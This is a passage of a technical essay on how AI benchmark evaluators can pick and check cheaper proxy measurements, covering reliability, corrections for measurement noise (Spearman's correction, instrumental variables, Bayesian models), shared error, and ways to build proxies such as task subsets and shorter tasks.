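An evaluator wants to know the models' true target scores, so the best measurement is the one that correlates most strongly with those. True scores have no noise, so the attenuation formula needs only the proxy's reliability. The proxy's correlation with true target scores is its true correlation times the square root of its reliability. An average of K target runs measures the right thing but with noise, so its correlation with true target scores is just the square root of its own reliability. Squaring both gives a rule. A proxy tracks true target scores better than K direct runs do when:

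(true correlation)² × proxy reliability > reliability of the K-run target average

For one run of B, the left side is 0.85² × 0.50, or 0.36. The reliability of one target run is 0.31, so one run of B is slightly better than one run of the target. If q is the left side, the number of target runs that would be as good as the proxy is q/(1 − q) times the ratio of within-model to between-model variance. That ratio is 36/16, or 2.25, in this example.

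| Measurement | Correlation with true target scores | Equivalent number of direct runs |
|---|---|---|
| One direct run | 0.55 | 1 |
| A, one run | 0.57 | 1.1 |
| A, average of four runs | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| A, unlimited runs | 0.60 | 1.3 |
| B, one run | 0.60 | 1.3 |
| B, average of four runs | 0.76 | 3.1 |
| B, unlimited runs | 0.85 | 5.9 |

Four runs of B are about as useful as three direct runs, so they are a good choice if they cost less. Repeating A is nearly useless because A is already reliable but measures something else. The evaluator can't work this out from the observed correlations of 0.32 and 0.33 alone, and needs to repeat each proxy to estimate its reliability.

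How much repetition helps depends on the source of the noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separated noise caused by a model giving different answers to the same question from noise caused by the choice of questions. When two models answered the same questions, the noise from varying answers was usually larger, so averaging repeated answers made it much easier to tell the models apart, which is encouraging for proxies made of questions.

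Educational testers have used the same rule for years. In *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, Haberman (2005) proposed guidelines for deciding whether to report a score on part of a test, such as the mathematics section, as well as the total. A section score is a direct but noisy measure of skill in that subject. The total also covers other subjects, but it is more reliable because it is based on more questions.

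Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, applied the method to a test for future primary school teachers, which had 30 questions in each of four subjects. They compared how much each score reduces the squared error in estimating a person's true section score, relative to guessing the average for everyone. The share removed equals the squared correlation with the true section score, so it is the same quantity as in the rule above:

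| Subject | Share of error removed by the section score | Share removed by the total score |
|---|---|---|
| Language arts and reading | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 |

A precise measure of something closely related is often better than a less precise measure of the right thing. The total score was a better guide than the section score in every subject except mathematics, where the section score was unusually reliable. Sinharay and colleagues also describe a survey of 25 tests, 16 of which had no section score that beat the total.

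A proxy that is better on average may still be worse for some models. Sinharay and colleagues describe a fictional examinee who scored 12 in mathematics, where the average was 19.4, but had a nearly average total. Her mathematics score gives an estimated true mathematics score of 13.1, while her total gives 18.3. A proxy would similarly overestimate a model that is unusually bad at the target for its general ability, and more runs of the proxy would not reveal the error. Even with unlimited runs of B, the true target scores would typically miss the fitted line by about 2 points, whereas averaging enough direct runs gives the true score.

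Plant breeders use an equivalent rule to decide whether to select plants on the trait they want or on a related one that is easier to measure. *Waterlogging Tolerance at Germination in Field Pea* calculates the efficiency of this indirect selection as the genetic correlation between the two traits times the square root of the ratio of their heritabilities. Heritability, the share of a trait's variation that comes from genetic differences, takes the place of reliability. If the result is above 1, selecting on the related trait works better. For one run of B against one direct run, the same calculation gives 0.85 × √(0.50/0.31), or 1.08.

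Breeders also account for time. In wheatgrass, *Development of whole‐genome prediction models to increase the rate of genetic gain* adjusts its comparison of methods for how many years each breeding cycle takes, so a less accurate method can rank higher if it is faster. A cheap proxy can likewise be worth using even when it is less accurate than a single direct run, if the evaluator can test far more models with it.

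### The effect of which models are compared

These figures all depend on how much the models differ, as well as on the test. Suppose the evaluator replaces the 12 models with a more varied group whose true target scores have a standard deviation of 8 points instead of 4. The target's noise variance stays at 36, but the between-model variance rises from 16 to 64. The reliability of one target run therefore rises from 0.31 to 64/(64 + 36), or 0.64, and the ceiling on observed correlations rises from 0.55 to 0.8.

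The proxies also look better in the varied group, assuming that the noise, the lines relating true proxy scores to true target scores, and the scatter around those lines stay the same. B's true correlation rises from 0.85 to 0.96 and its reliability from 0.50 to 0.84, because the models are also further apart on B. B's observed correlation with one target run rises from 0.33 to 0.71, and A's rises from 0.32 to 0.73, slightly above B's.

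An evaluator who tested the proxies on the varied group would probably be pleased with both and might choose A. That would be reasonable for sorting weak models from strong ones, but a bad choice for comparing models of similar strength, where a four-run average of B is much better. The safest approach is therefore to calculate the correlation on a group of models about as varied as those the proxy will later compare.

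Real evaluations can differ as much as the example does. The single-run reliabilities from Business Arena imply a ceiling of 0.79 for all 15 models but only 0.26 for the six in the middle of the ranking. A proxy could correlate well with net worth across all 15 models and hardly at all within those six, even if it measured the relevant skill perfectly.

The problem is worse when an evaluator predicts improvement from one version of a model to the next. Halkiewicz credits Griliches and Hausman (1986) with showing that taking differences removes much of the real variation and leaves most of the noise. Suppose the true scores of old and new versions each have a variance of 16 and correlate at 0.8. The true improvements have a variance of only 6.4, while the noise from one run of each version adds 72. The reliability of a measured improvement is 6.4/78.4, or 0.08, so even a perfect predictor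 of true improvement would correlate with measured improvement at only about 0.29.

### Where the formulas fail

The most serious failure is *shared error*, noise that affects both the proxy and the target. Suppose an evaluator uses the number of successful tool calls in a target run as a proxy for that run's score. A network failure would lower both, so the two would correlate even if the number of successful tool calls were unrelated to the model's true score.

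The wheatgrass study gives a formula for this, which adds a second term to the attenuation formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(proxy reliability × target reliability) + noise correlation × √((1 − proxy reliability) × (1 − target reliability))

Suppose a useless proxy has a true correlation of zero with the target, a reliability of 0.50 and noise that correlates at 0.5 with the target's noise. Its observed correlation with one target run would be 0.5 × √(0.50 × 0.69), or 0.29, nearly as high as the figures for A and B. If B's noise were correlated with the target's in the same way, B's observed correlation would be 0.63, well above the supposed ceiling of 0.55. The simplest protection is to score the proxy and the target on separate runs, but this works only if the runs don't share a temporary fault, such as an overloaded server that affects one model on the day of both tests.

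Noise can also differ between models. The attenuation formula still holds for the whole group if reliability is calculated from the average noise variance, but the choice between a proxy and a direct run may depend on the model. In Business Arena, Gemini 3.1 Pro was about 3.5 times as noisy as GPT-5.5. One run would have a reliability of 0.88 if every model were as noisy as GPT-5.5, but 0.36 if every model were as noisy as Gemini. A proxy that correlated at 0.7 with true scores would remove 49% of the squared error, so it would beat a direct run at Gemini's noise level but do much worse than one at GPT-5.5's.

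Unequal noise may be less of a problem for ordinary question sets. Wang compared all pairs of models across many evaluations and found that most evaluations had their own highly predictable level of total noise, whichever pair was compared.

Noise can also hide a real difference between models when scores are near the top or bottom of the scale, because the gap between the scores shrinks more than the noise does. Suppose a model passes 50% of the tasks on a 50-task benchmark, and a better model has twice the odds of passing each task. The better model passes about 67%, so the gap is 17 points, and the run-to-run standard deviation is at most about 7 points. If the weaker model instead passes 98%, doubling the odds raises the score only to about 99%. The gap is then 1 point, and the standard deviation is at most 2 points.

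A single reliability figure can hide this loss of precision. Stanford AIMS Lab warns that a benchmark can be highly reliable overall but unreliable for the strongest models, once every question is easy for them. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) describes high scores bunching together until the leaderboard no longer separates the models. The relationship between proxy and target also stops being linear, because the proxy scores can keep rising after the target scores have levelled off. More runs can't make it linear again, so the evaluator needs harder tasks.

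The formula for the slope also fails when the proxy records a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a model can complete a task. Halkiewicz explains that the error then depends on the truth, because a wrong result is always too low for a capable model and too high for an incapable one. If half the models are capable and the test is wrong 20% of the time for both groups, two runs would correlate at 0.36. An evaluator who took that as the reliability would expect the slope to shrink to 36% of its true value, but it would shrink only to 60%.

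## Correcting a correlation for noise

Spearman's correction, also called *disattenuation*, runs the attenuation formula backwards:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(proxy reliability × target reliability)

In the invented example, one run of proxy B has a reliability of 0.50, one run of the target has a reliability of 0.31, and the two correlate at 0.33 on average. Dividing 0.33 by the square root of 0.50 × 0.31, which is 0.39, gives B's true correlation with the target, 0.85. The same calculation raises A's correlation from 0.32 to 0.60. An evaluator who knew the reliabilities could therefore see that B is much more closely related to the target than A is, even though their raw correlations are almost equal.

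In practice the evaluator has only estimates of the reliabilities, and the correction is very sensitive to them. If the target's reliability were estimated at 0.10, B's corrected correlation would be 0.33/√(0.50 × 0.10), or about 1.5, although no correlation can exceed 1. An estimate that low wouldn't be unusual, because with 12 models and three runs each, the 95% interval for the reliability of one target run goes from about −0.03 to 0.68. B's corrected correlation would be 0.57 at the top of that interval, and the formula is undefined at zero or below.

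Small groups of models also bias the reliability estimate downwards. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) gives a formula for the bias. For 12 models with a true three-run reliability of 0.57, the estimate averages 0.48. Dividing by a number that is too small makes the corrected correlation too large.

The correction also magnifies the error in the correlation, even if the reliabilities are known exactly. A correlation of 0.33 among 12 models has a 95% interval from about −0.30 to 0.76. Dividing both ends by 0.39 widens the interval to run from −0.76 to 1.94, which excludes only correlations below −0.76.

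In *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error*, Moss (2019) warns that a corrected correlation above 1 tempts researchers to conclude that two tests measure essentially the same thing, although chance explains the result equally well. In his example, 488 schoolchildren filled in two questionnaires about how they saw themselves. The scores correlated at 0.57 and had reliabilities of 0.56 and 0.55, so the corrected correlation was 1.03.

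### Correlations above one

Li and Ni found a more extreme case with CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training photographs in 100 classes. They trained an image-recognition network on it several times, changing only the random seed, and gave each photograph two difficulty scores. EL2N measures the size of the network's error early in training. Dynamic uncertainty measures how much the network's confidence in the right answer fluctuates during training.

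Within each class of about 500 photographs, Li and Ni averaged each score over two training runs, correlated the averages and applied Spearman's correction. The result was above 1 or below −1 in 70 of the 100 classes. The most extreme value was about 24,000, but its size mostly reflects the arbitrary minimum of one in a billion that Li and Ni set for the product of reliabilities to avoid dividing by zero.

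Reliabilities near zero explain only some of the impossible correlations. Three classes failed a lenient test for reliability above zero, so at least 67 classes passed it and still gave an impossible correlation. Both scores came from the same two training runs, and shared errors probably raised the observed correlations. Li and Ni present these values to illustrate the failure, not as estimates.

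Using some runs for the correlation and others for the reliabilities makes the correlation independent of the reliability estimates, so one unlucky run can't distort both, but Li and Ni prove that the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true correlation) is still infinite. Squaring the corrected correlation still puts the estimated reliability itself in the denominator, so the error depends on the average of 1 divided by that estimate. Suppose an estimate close to zero is equally likely to fall anywhere in that region. It is then ten times less likely to fall between 0.001 and 0.01 than between 0.01 and 0.1, but 1 divided by the estimate is ten times larger there, so both ranges add the same amount to the average. The range from 0.0001 to 0.001 adds that amount too, as does every tenfold smaller range after it, so the total is infinite.

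The proof doesn't require normally distributed noise, and it covers only cases where both estimates are positive, since the correction is otherwise undefined. A typical correction may still be close to the true value even though the average is infinite. The extreme values come from estimates just above zero, which become exponentially rarer as the number of units (the photographs, models or other things being compared) grows. An evaluator could ignore them with 500 units and decent reliability, but with the 12 models of the invented example, the estimated reliability of a three-run target average would be zero or negative about 7% of the time, and often uncomfortably small.

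### Correcting only when both reliabilities pass a test

Li and Ni's own method corrects a correlation only if both measures clearly separate the units. For example, suppose the evaluator runs B and the target three times each on all 12 models. The three-run averages have reliabilities of 0.75 for B and 0.57 for the target, and we assume they correlate at the expected value of 0.556.

For each measure, the evaluator first divides the mean square between models by the mean square within models. The ratio is 84/36, or 2.33, for the target and 4 for B. If the models had identical true scores, the ratio would exceed 1.85 only 10% of the time. Both ratios are above 1.85, so the evaluator applies the correction. If either had been below 1.85, the evaluator would report the uncorrected correlation, 0.556, and note that the data did not support a correction.

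Next comes an upper confidence bound for each reliability, set so that it is at least as high as the true reliability 90% of the time. The bound is 1 − (1 − estimate)/2.10, where 2.10 is another cut-off from the F distribution. This gives 0.796 for the target and 0.881 for B. Dividing by these bounds instead of the estimates keeps the correction small:

0.556 / √(0.796 × 0.881) ≈ 0.66

If the correlation comes from a different number of runs than the reliabilities, the evaluator converts the bounds with the Spearman–Brown formula. If the noise depends strongly on the score, the evaluator computes a second bound by resampling the units and uses the larger one. Li and Ni consider the dependence strong when the rank correlation between each unit's average score and its variance across runs is above 0.5 or below −0.5. With only 12 models, a rank correlation that large appears by chance about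 one time in ten. Finally, the evaluator limits the result to between −1 and 1.

The corrected value of 0.66 is closer than 0.556 to the true correlation of 0.85, but still well short of it. With 12 models and three runs, any measure that passes the test has an upper bound of at least 0.74, so the method can raise a correlation by at most 35%. Recovering 0.85 from 0.556 would take a rise of 53%. If the whole exercise were repeated many times, the target would fail the test by chance about 35% of the time and B about 9% of the time, so the correlation would stay uncorrected in roughly four out of ten repeats.

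Li and Ni simulated their method on data with a true correlation of 0.4, three runs per unit and a three-run reliability of only 0.2 for both measures. The middle three columns give the mean squared error:

| Units | No correction | Spearman's correction, cut off at 1 and −1 | Li and Ni's method | Share of datasets left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 94% |
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 87% |
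| 100 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 75% |
| 500 | 0.105 | 0.07 | 0.048 | 12% |

With 500 units, their method more than halves the squared error, reducing the typical error from 0.32 to 0.22. With 100 units or fewer, it mostly returns the raw correlation, so it is no more accurate. Its advantage at these sizes is that it avoids the larger errors of Spearman's correction, which with 20 units has four times the squared error of the raw correlation. Limiting Spearman's corrected values to the range from −1 to 1 doesn't solve the problem, because many of them then pile up at the two limits.

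No simulation had as few as 12 units, and a reliability of 0.2 is lower than in the invented example. The simulation closest to the example had 50 units and a three-run reliability of 0.5 for both measures, and the method reduced its mean squared error only from 0.060 to 0.055. The method is therefore likely to be of little help to an evaluator with a dozen models.

Leaving a correlation uncorrected also works less well for strong proxies, which are the ones evaluators hope to find. With 50 units and a true correlation of 0.8 instead of 0.4, the raw correlation had a mean squared error of 0.43, and Li and Ni's method had 0.42. An alternative method, which sets a minimum value for the reliabilities, chosen by simulating data from the fitted model, had an error of 0.29. But when the true correlation was 0, its error was 0.19, compared with 0.02 for the raw correlation, so it helps only if evaluators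 already have reason to think that the proxy is good.

Li and Ni don't claim that their method is optimal. The confidence levels depend on the noise being normally distributed and equally large for every unit, but in Business Arena its size varied between units. When the assumptions hold, there is at least an 80% probability that the corrected value is no larger than a correction with the true reliabilities would give. The raw correlation also meets that standard, so meeting it limits the risk of correcting too much but doesn't show that the corrected value is accurate.

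### Using one run as an instrument for another

Economists usually deal with noisy measurements by using an *instrument*, a second variable that is related to the true score but not to the noise in the first measurement. Another run of the same test can serve as the instrument. *Generalizations to Corrections for the Effects of Measurement Error* (2021) describes repeated measurements as a special case of instrumental data.

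Suppose the evaluator runs B twice on each model. An ordinary regression on one run gives a slope of about 0.43, half the slope for noise-free scores. The instrumental estimate is the covariance between the target and the second run, divided by the covariance between the two runs of B. The noise in one run is unrelated to the noise in the other, so it drops out of both covariances, and the result is 13.6/16, or 0.85, which is the correct slope for noise-free scores on B. To get the true correlation, the evaluator also needs two runs of the target, and divides 13.6 by the square root of the product of the two between-run covariances, √(16 × 16), which again gives 0.85.

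This method still divides by an uncertain number, the covariance between two runs. Like an estimated reliability, it can be near zero or negative when there are few models or the runs are noisy. In Li and Ni's simulations with 50 or fewer units and a reliability of 0.2, a correlation calculated this way was undefined or impossible in 48% to 68% of datasets. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) shows that when both measures are standardised to the same variance, an adjusted instrumental estimate is identical to an ordinary slope adjusted for the correlation between the two measures. An evaluator with repeated runs therefore gains little new information by switching between the two methods.

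Geneticists have used polygenic indices to test how much data the instrumental method needs. A polygenic index adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait such as years of education. It is noisy because researchers estimate those effects from a limited number of people. In *Overcoming attenuation bias in regressions using polygenic indices*, van Kippersluis, Biroli and colleagues (2023) simulated data with a true slope of 0.5, split it in two, built an index from each half and used each index as an instrument for the other.

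| Quality of the index | People in the analysis | Uncorrected slope (95% interval) | Instrumental slope (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1,000 | 0.209 (0.147 to 0.271) | 0.522 (0.015 to 1.029) |
| Weak | 16,000 | 0.204 (0.188 to 0.219) | 0.500 (0.403 to 0.598) |
| Strong | 1,000 | 0.392 (0.334 to 0.450) | 0.505 (0.417 to 0.593) |

The uncorrected slopes are precise but biased, and adding more people makes them more precise without removing the bias. The instrumental slopes are right on average, but with a weak index their interval covers nearly everything between 0 and 1, even with 1,000 people. Reliability matters a great deal here. *One Instrument to Rule Them All* (2021), which studies how far standard intervals can be trusted with a single instrument, likewise concludes that measurement error causes little trouble for those intervals if reliability is reasonably high.

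The method also fails if the instrument isn't valid. Li (2025), in *Assessing Measurement Error in Linear Instrumental Variables Models*, notes that bias remains when the measurement error correlates with the instrument, and gives bounds instead of a single estimate. Repeated runs would have correlated errors if a fault at the model's provider affected both. *Generalizations to Corrections for the Effects of Measurement Error* warns that an invalid instrument can cause a large bias even when the original bias was small. Dong and Millimet (2023), in *Embrace the Noise*, compare ordinary and instrumental estimates and argue for ignoring measurement error in some cases.

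For predicting target scores from single runs of B, the uncorrected slope of 0.43 remains the right one.

### Deming regression and simulation-extrapolation

Ordinary regression treats the proxy scores as exact and measures each point's distance from the line only along the target axis. *Deming regression* allows for noise in both the proxy and target scores. It fits the line using the ratio of the two noise variances, which the evaluator supplies. Here the ratio is 36/16, or 2.25.

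Deming regression assumes that the true scores lie exactly on a line, so that all the scatter is noise. That is sensible for two instruments that measure the same thing, such as two blood tests for the same substance, but not for a proxy. B's true correlation with the target is 0.85, so some models really are better or worse at the target than their B scores imply. Deming regression treats this real disagreement as noise and gives a slope of 0.94 instead of 0.85. The error could be larger for a less relevant proxy. The method also produces a line, not a correlation, so it doesn't show how closely the proxy tracks the target. It is most useful for comparing two versions of one test, such as the same tasks run on two sets of machines.

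*Simulation-extrapolation* estimates the slope without noise by first adding artificial noise to the data. With B's actual noise variance of 16, the slope is 0.43. Doubling that variance lowers the slope to about 0.28, and tripling it lowers the slope to about 0.21. The evaluator then fits a curve through these points and extends it back to a noise variance of zero.

The answer depends on the curve fitted to the three points. A quadratic gives a slope of 0.64 at zero noise, while the curve that follows from the attenuation formula gives the correct 0.85. For an ordinary slope or correlation, an evaluator who knows the right curve can use the formula directly and doesn't need the simulation. The simulation is more useful for quantities without a simple formula, such as a rank correlation or the chance that a proxy picks the best model. The evaluator must still know the size of the noise and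 imitate it realistically. Halkiewicz notes that researchers developed this method, like many other corrections, for normally distributed noise, which poorly describes scores close to 0% or 100%.

### Estimating the true scores and their correlation together

A *hierarchical Bayesian model* estimates the true scores together with their correlation and the variances. At the lower level, each run's score equals the AI model's true score plus noise. At the upper level, each AI model's true scores on the proxy and the target come from a population in which the two correlate to an unknown degree. Before seeing the data, the evaluator chooses a *prior*, which specifies how plausible each value of the correlation and the variances is. The evaluator then uses the data to update the prior.

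The result is a range of plausible correlations, all between −1 and 1. Uncertainty about the reliabilities automatically widens this range, so a reliability near zero produces a wide range rather than an impossible correlation. The statistical model can also handle pass-fail tasks, different amounts of noise, and different numbers of runs per AI model, if the evaluator builds these in.

With few models, however, the prior has a large influence. Suppose the three-run averages have an observed correlation of 0.556 and the evaluator knows both reliabilities exactly. If the prior makes every correlation from −1 to 1 equally plausible, the 95% range for the true correlation is about −0.16 to 0.98. If the prior rules out negative correlations, the range is about 0.09 to 0.98. The evaluator can then conclude that B is related to the target, but only because of that assumption. Uncertainty about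 the reliabilities would widen both ranges.

This is probably the best of the alternatives for an evaluator who has real prior information, such as results from dozens of similar proxies on earlier models. Without such information, its main benefit is to make clear how little an evaluator can learn from 12 models. Evaluators who use it should report the results under at least two priors.

### Shared error

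All these methods give wrong results when the proxy and the target share error, unless the evaluator models that error explicitly. Shared error can easily arise when the proxy is taken from the target run itself, as with the share of tests passed in the first hour or the results on 10 of the target's 50 tasks.

Spearman's correction also inflates any correlation caused by shared error, because it divides the whole observed correlation by a number less than 1. The useless proxy described earlier correlated at 0.29 with one target run because of shared error alone. Correcting with the exact reliabilities would raise that to 0.75, and the proxy would look better than A.

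Li and Ni found that errors in the CIFAR-100 scores for EL2N and dynamic uncertainty correlated at 0.28 when both scores came from the same training run. In a simulation with a single-run reliability of 0.5 and two runs per unit, an error correlation of 0.3 added 0.15 to the corrected correlation, and one of 0.6 added 0.29. Doubling the number of runs halved the inflation.

Scoring the proxy and the target on separate runs, as this remedy requires, need not mean running the models more times. With three runs of each model, an evaluator can pair the proxy score from one run with the target score from another in six ways, then average the six covariances.

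Li and Ni applied the remedy to all 50,000 photographs. They took EL2N from one training run and dynamic uncertainty from another, and estimated the reliabilities from two further runs. Their method raised the observed correlation from 0.64 to 0.88. Spearman's correction gave between 0.89 and 0.98, depending on which of the four runs served which purpose. The two corrections nearly agree with this many photographs, but the true correlation is unknown, so this comparison can't show whether either is accurate.

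Shared error can also lower a correlation. Li and Ni simulated moving points with noisy position measurements and correlated each step with the next. An error that lengthens the step before a position shortens the step after it, so points that kept moving in the same direction seemed to keep turning back. When both steps came from the same measurements, the estimates were off by 0.44 on average, and dividing by a reliability could not fix that. When the steps came from two independent sets of measurements, the average error after correction was below 0.001. An evaluator would have the same problem if they used a model's first target score as a proxy for its improvement on the second, because an unlucky first run lowers that score and exaggerates the improvement.

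Running the proxy and the target on different days, and testing the models in a different order each time, makes a lasting fault less likely to affect the same model twice.

### When to correct

An evaluator should always report the raw correlation, both reliabilities, and the number of models and runs behind them, so that readers can apply the correction they prefer. A corrected value is worth adding when the proxy and target scores come from separate runs, both reliabilities pass Li and Ni's test, the noise is about equally large for all models, and there are enough models to make the interval around the corrected value usefully narrow. In that case, dividing by the upper bounds is safer than dividing by the estimates.

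Some decisions don't require a correction. Halkiewicz argues, for regression slopes, that correcting a result requires a good estimate of the reliability, but checking whether a conclusion is safe requires only a bound on it. The same reasoning applies to proxies. If the proxy and the target evaluation share no error, noise shrinks the correlation between them on average. So if the evaluator needs a true correlation of at least 0.6 and the raw correlation is clearly above 0.6 across many models, the proxy qualifies whatever the reliabilities are.

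When the conditions for a correction don't hold, a range is better than a single corrected value. The most common interval for a corrected correlation treats the reliabilities as exact. In Moss's simulations, with samples of 50 to 400, it contained the true correlation 82% of the time on average instead of the intended 95%. Moss's own method keeps every possible true correlation for which some combination of reliabilities would make the data reasonably likely. The version he recommends for small samples contained the true correlation about 99% of the time, so its ranges are wider than necessary. For the schoolchildren's questionnaires, it gives a range of 0.84 to 1 instead of the impossible value of 1.03.

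For B, the three-run averages pass the test on both reliabilities, but 12 models are too few to make the correction useful. If the evaluator treats each reliability as an estimate from 12 models, Moss's method gives a range of about −0.5 to 1 for the true correlation. The evaluator would therefore report that range along with the raw correlation of 0.56 and the reliabilities of 0.75 and 0.57.

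## Finding and building candidate proxies

In practice, proxy A from the invented example, which is consistent but only moderately related to the target, might be a few hundred exam questions. Proxy B, which is noisier but more closely related, might be a dozen short agent tasks. Candidates often trade consistency for closeness to the target, because tasks that resemble the target tend to be expensive, and an evaluator who can afford only a few of them gets a noisy score.

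### Subsets of the target's tasks

The simplest candidate is a subset of the target's own tasks. The evaluator already has the tasks, the grader and the scaffold, and the proxy clearly measures something close to the target. But the saving is limited, because each remaining task costs as much to run as before.

Ndzomga proposes keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. The rule comes from *item response theory*, a method from educational testing in which the chance p of passing a task depends on the gap between the test-taker's ability and the task's difficulty. In its simplest version, a small increase in ability raises p by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), which is also the variance of the result. A task's usefulness for measuring ability is the square of the rise in p divided by the variance, so it is proportional to p(1 − p) too. Tasks with a 50% pass rate therefore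 have the noisiest results, but they are also the most useful because their pass rates change most with ability. Each provides about as much information as five tasks with a 5% pass rate.

Ndzomga tested the rule on eight benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. For five of the eight, this table compares it with random subsets of the same size. The last three columns give rank correlations with the full benchmark, averaged over several ways of dividing the agents into those used for choosing tasks and those used for testing:

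| Benchmark | Tasks kept | Middling tasks | Random tasks, average | Random tasks, worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 39 of 89 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| GAIA | 77 of 165 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 to 0.99 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 50-task version | 20 of 50 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.70 to 0.98 |
| Online Mind2Web | 86 of 300 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.54 to 0.96 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 4 of 65 | 0.74 | 0.36 | −0.19 to 0.73 |

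Choosing tasks of middling difficulty mainly helps avoid an unlucky draw of tasks. The rule fails on SciCode, which has only four such tasks. On the other seven benchmarks, it removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. A reduction in that range would save about $95 of the typical $163 cost of the 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. The evaluator first needs full runs of five to ten agents to estimate the tasks' pass rates, though Ndzomga puts the number needed for stable results closer to 15.

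Ndzomga chose the tasks without using the results of the agents being tested, so the choice doesn't inflate these correlations. But each agent's subset score came from the same run as its full score, so the two share some of the same random error. Suppose 21 of 50 tasks have a 50% pass rate, the other 29 have a 10% pass rate, and all the agents are equally good. The differences between their scores are then noise, and two thirds of the noise variance comes from the 21 tasks. Scores on those tasks would still correlate with the full scores at about 0.82. The 0.92 correlation for SWE-bench Verified is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The Terminal-Bench data include five attempts at each task, so an evaluator could check the rule on that benchmark by comparing subset scores from some attempts with full scores from the others.

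### Predicting results task by task

In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) used item response theory to predict whether a given agent will solve a given task. They modeled an agent's ability as the sum of separate ability scores for its language model and its scaffold. Because the same models and scaffolds often appear on several leaderboards, the researchers could combine the leaderboards' data and predict results for a model and scaffold that nobody had run together.

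They measure accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. For new pairings on SWE-bench Verified, they reached 0.930, but using each task's average pass rate as the prediction for every agent already gave 0.852. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from knowing which tasks are hard, which doesn't help to rank agents.

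Knowing which tasks are hard is useful for building a subset, and Ge and colleagues can estimate difficulty before any agent has tried the tasks. They had a language model rate each task after reading the problem, the project's code, the tests and the correct solution, and combined these ratings with a numerical summary of the text. On unseen tasks from SWE-bench Verified, accuracy was 0.841, compared with 0.718 using only each agent's average pass rate. On SWE-bench Pro, which was entirely absent from the data, their best result was 0.696. An evaluator could use such estimates to guess which tasks are moderately difficult, then correct the guesses as results come in.

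Ge and colleagues also tried *adaptive testing*, in which the evaluator updates the estimate of the agent's ability after each task and then picks the task with a predicted pass rate closest to 50%. They based the starting estimate on the ability scores of the agent's model and scaffold. Before the agent attempted any tasks, this estimate was off by 0.79 on the ability scale, the difference between a 50% and a 69% chance of passing the same task. Random task selection without a starting estimate took about ten tasks to reach the same accuracy. After about 40 tasks, the methods were equally accurate.

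The starting estimate requires earlier results for both the model and the scaffold, so it can't help with a new model, the kind evaluators most often want to test. Shared error is a problem here too, because Ge and colleagues compared each estimate with an ability calculated from the agent's full results, which included the tasks used to make the estimate.

### Shorter tasks of the same kind

If a day-long task costs too much, an evaluator can test models on similar tasks that take ten minutes. This saves far more than dropping half of the long tasks, but the short tasks may not require the same abilities. For example, an agent that can fix a single function may still lose track of its plan after several hours.

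Short tasks show smaller differences between models than long tasks that require the same abilities. Suppose every step of a task has the same chance of success, and one failure ruins the task. On ten-step tasks, a model that succeeds at 99% of steps completes 90% of the tasks, and a model that succeeds at 98% of steps completes 82%. On 100-step tasks, the same models complete 37% and 13%.

Small errors in the measured short-task pass rate also become large errors in the prediction. In this example, the predicted long-task pass rate is the short-task pass rate raised to the tenth power. A short-task pass rate of 90% predicts 35% on the long tasks, but 87% predicts 25% and 93% predicts 48%. The evaluator therefore needs many short tasks to predict the long-task score precisely, even if the formula is exactly right. The formula usually isn't exactly right, because agents can notice and repair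 some of their mistakes.

*Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* (Ududec, 2025) applies a theory of this kind to data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. The theory breaks a long task into steps and multiplies the chances of success at each step. It reproduced the correlations between different models' results, which the original analysis had missed. How the tasks relate to one another is still an open question, and an evaluator would need to know this to choose the short tasks that best predict a particular long one.

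### Partial credit and likelihood

Recording more than a pass or a fail also gets more information from a task. A task with ten parts can give a score from 0 to 10, so an agent that completes nine parts scores higher than one that completes none. This can reduce the number of runs needed, though it doesn't make each run cheaper.

Partial credit helps more on harder tasks. Suppose a task has ten independent parts, and passing requires completing all of them. A model with a 93% chance of completing each part passes 48% of such tasks, and a model with a 90% chance passes 35%. Telling them apart takes about 1.5 times as many tasks with pass-fail scores as with partial credit. If the chances are 70% and 65%, the models pass only 2.8% and 1.3% of tasks, and pass-fail scoring needs more than ten times as many tasks. The advantage is smaller if one mistake tends to spoil several parts. Partial credit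 can also reward the wrong thing, for example if most points come from setting up files rather than solving the problem.

*Likelihood scores* don't require the model to solve anything. The evaluator calculates the probability the model assigns to a correct answer. One version is *bits per byte*, the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability divided by the answer's length in bytes. If a model assigns a probability of 1 in 16 to an eight-byte answer, that is 4 bits, or 0.5 bits per byte. Lower is better, and the score can improve long before the model gets any answers right.

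Likelihood scores require the model's probabilities, which many hosted models don't provide. The scores also measure how well a model predicts someone else's solution. An agent may solve the problem in a different way, and a model may assign a high probability to a good solution without being able to produce it.

### Smaller models as stand-ins for larger ones

Developers who are choosing between training datasets can't afford to train a large model on each one, so they train small models and assume that the dataset that works best for those will also work best for the large model. This proxy is for making training decisions, and an outside evaluator can't use it to judge how good a finished model is. But the most detailed research on what makes a benchmark a good proxy comes from this work.

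*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) used models of several sizes trained on 25 datasets. For all pairs of datasets, it measured the share that the small models ranked in the same order as the large models. It calls this share *decision accuracy*, and random guessing would give 50%.

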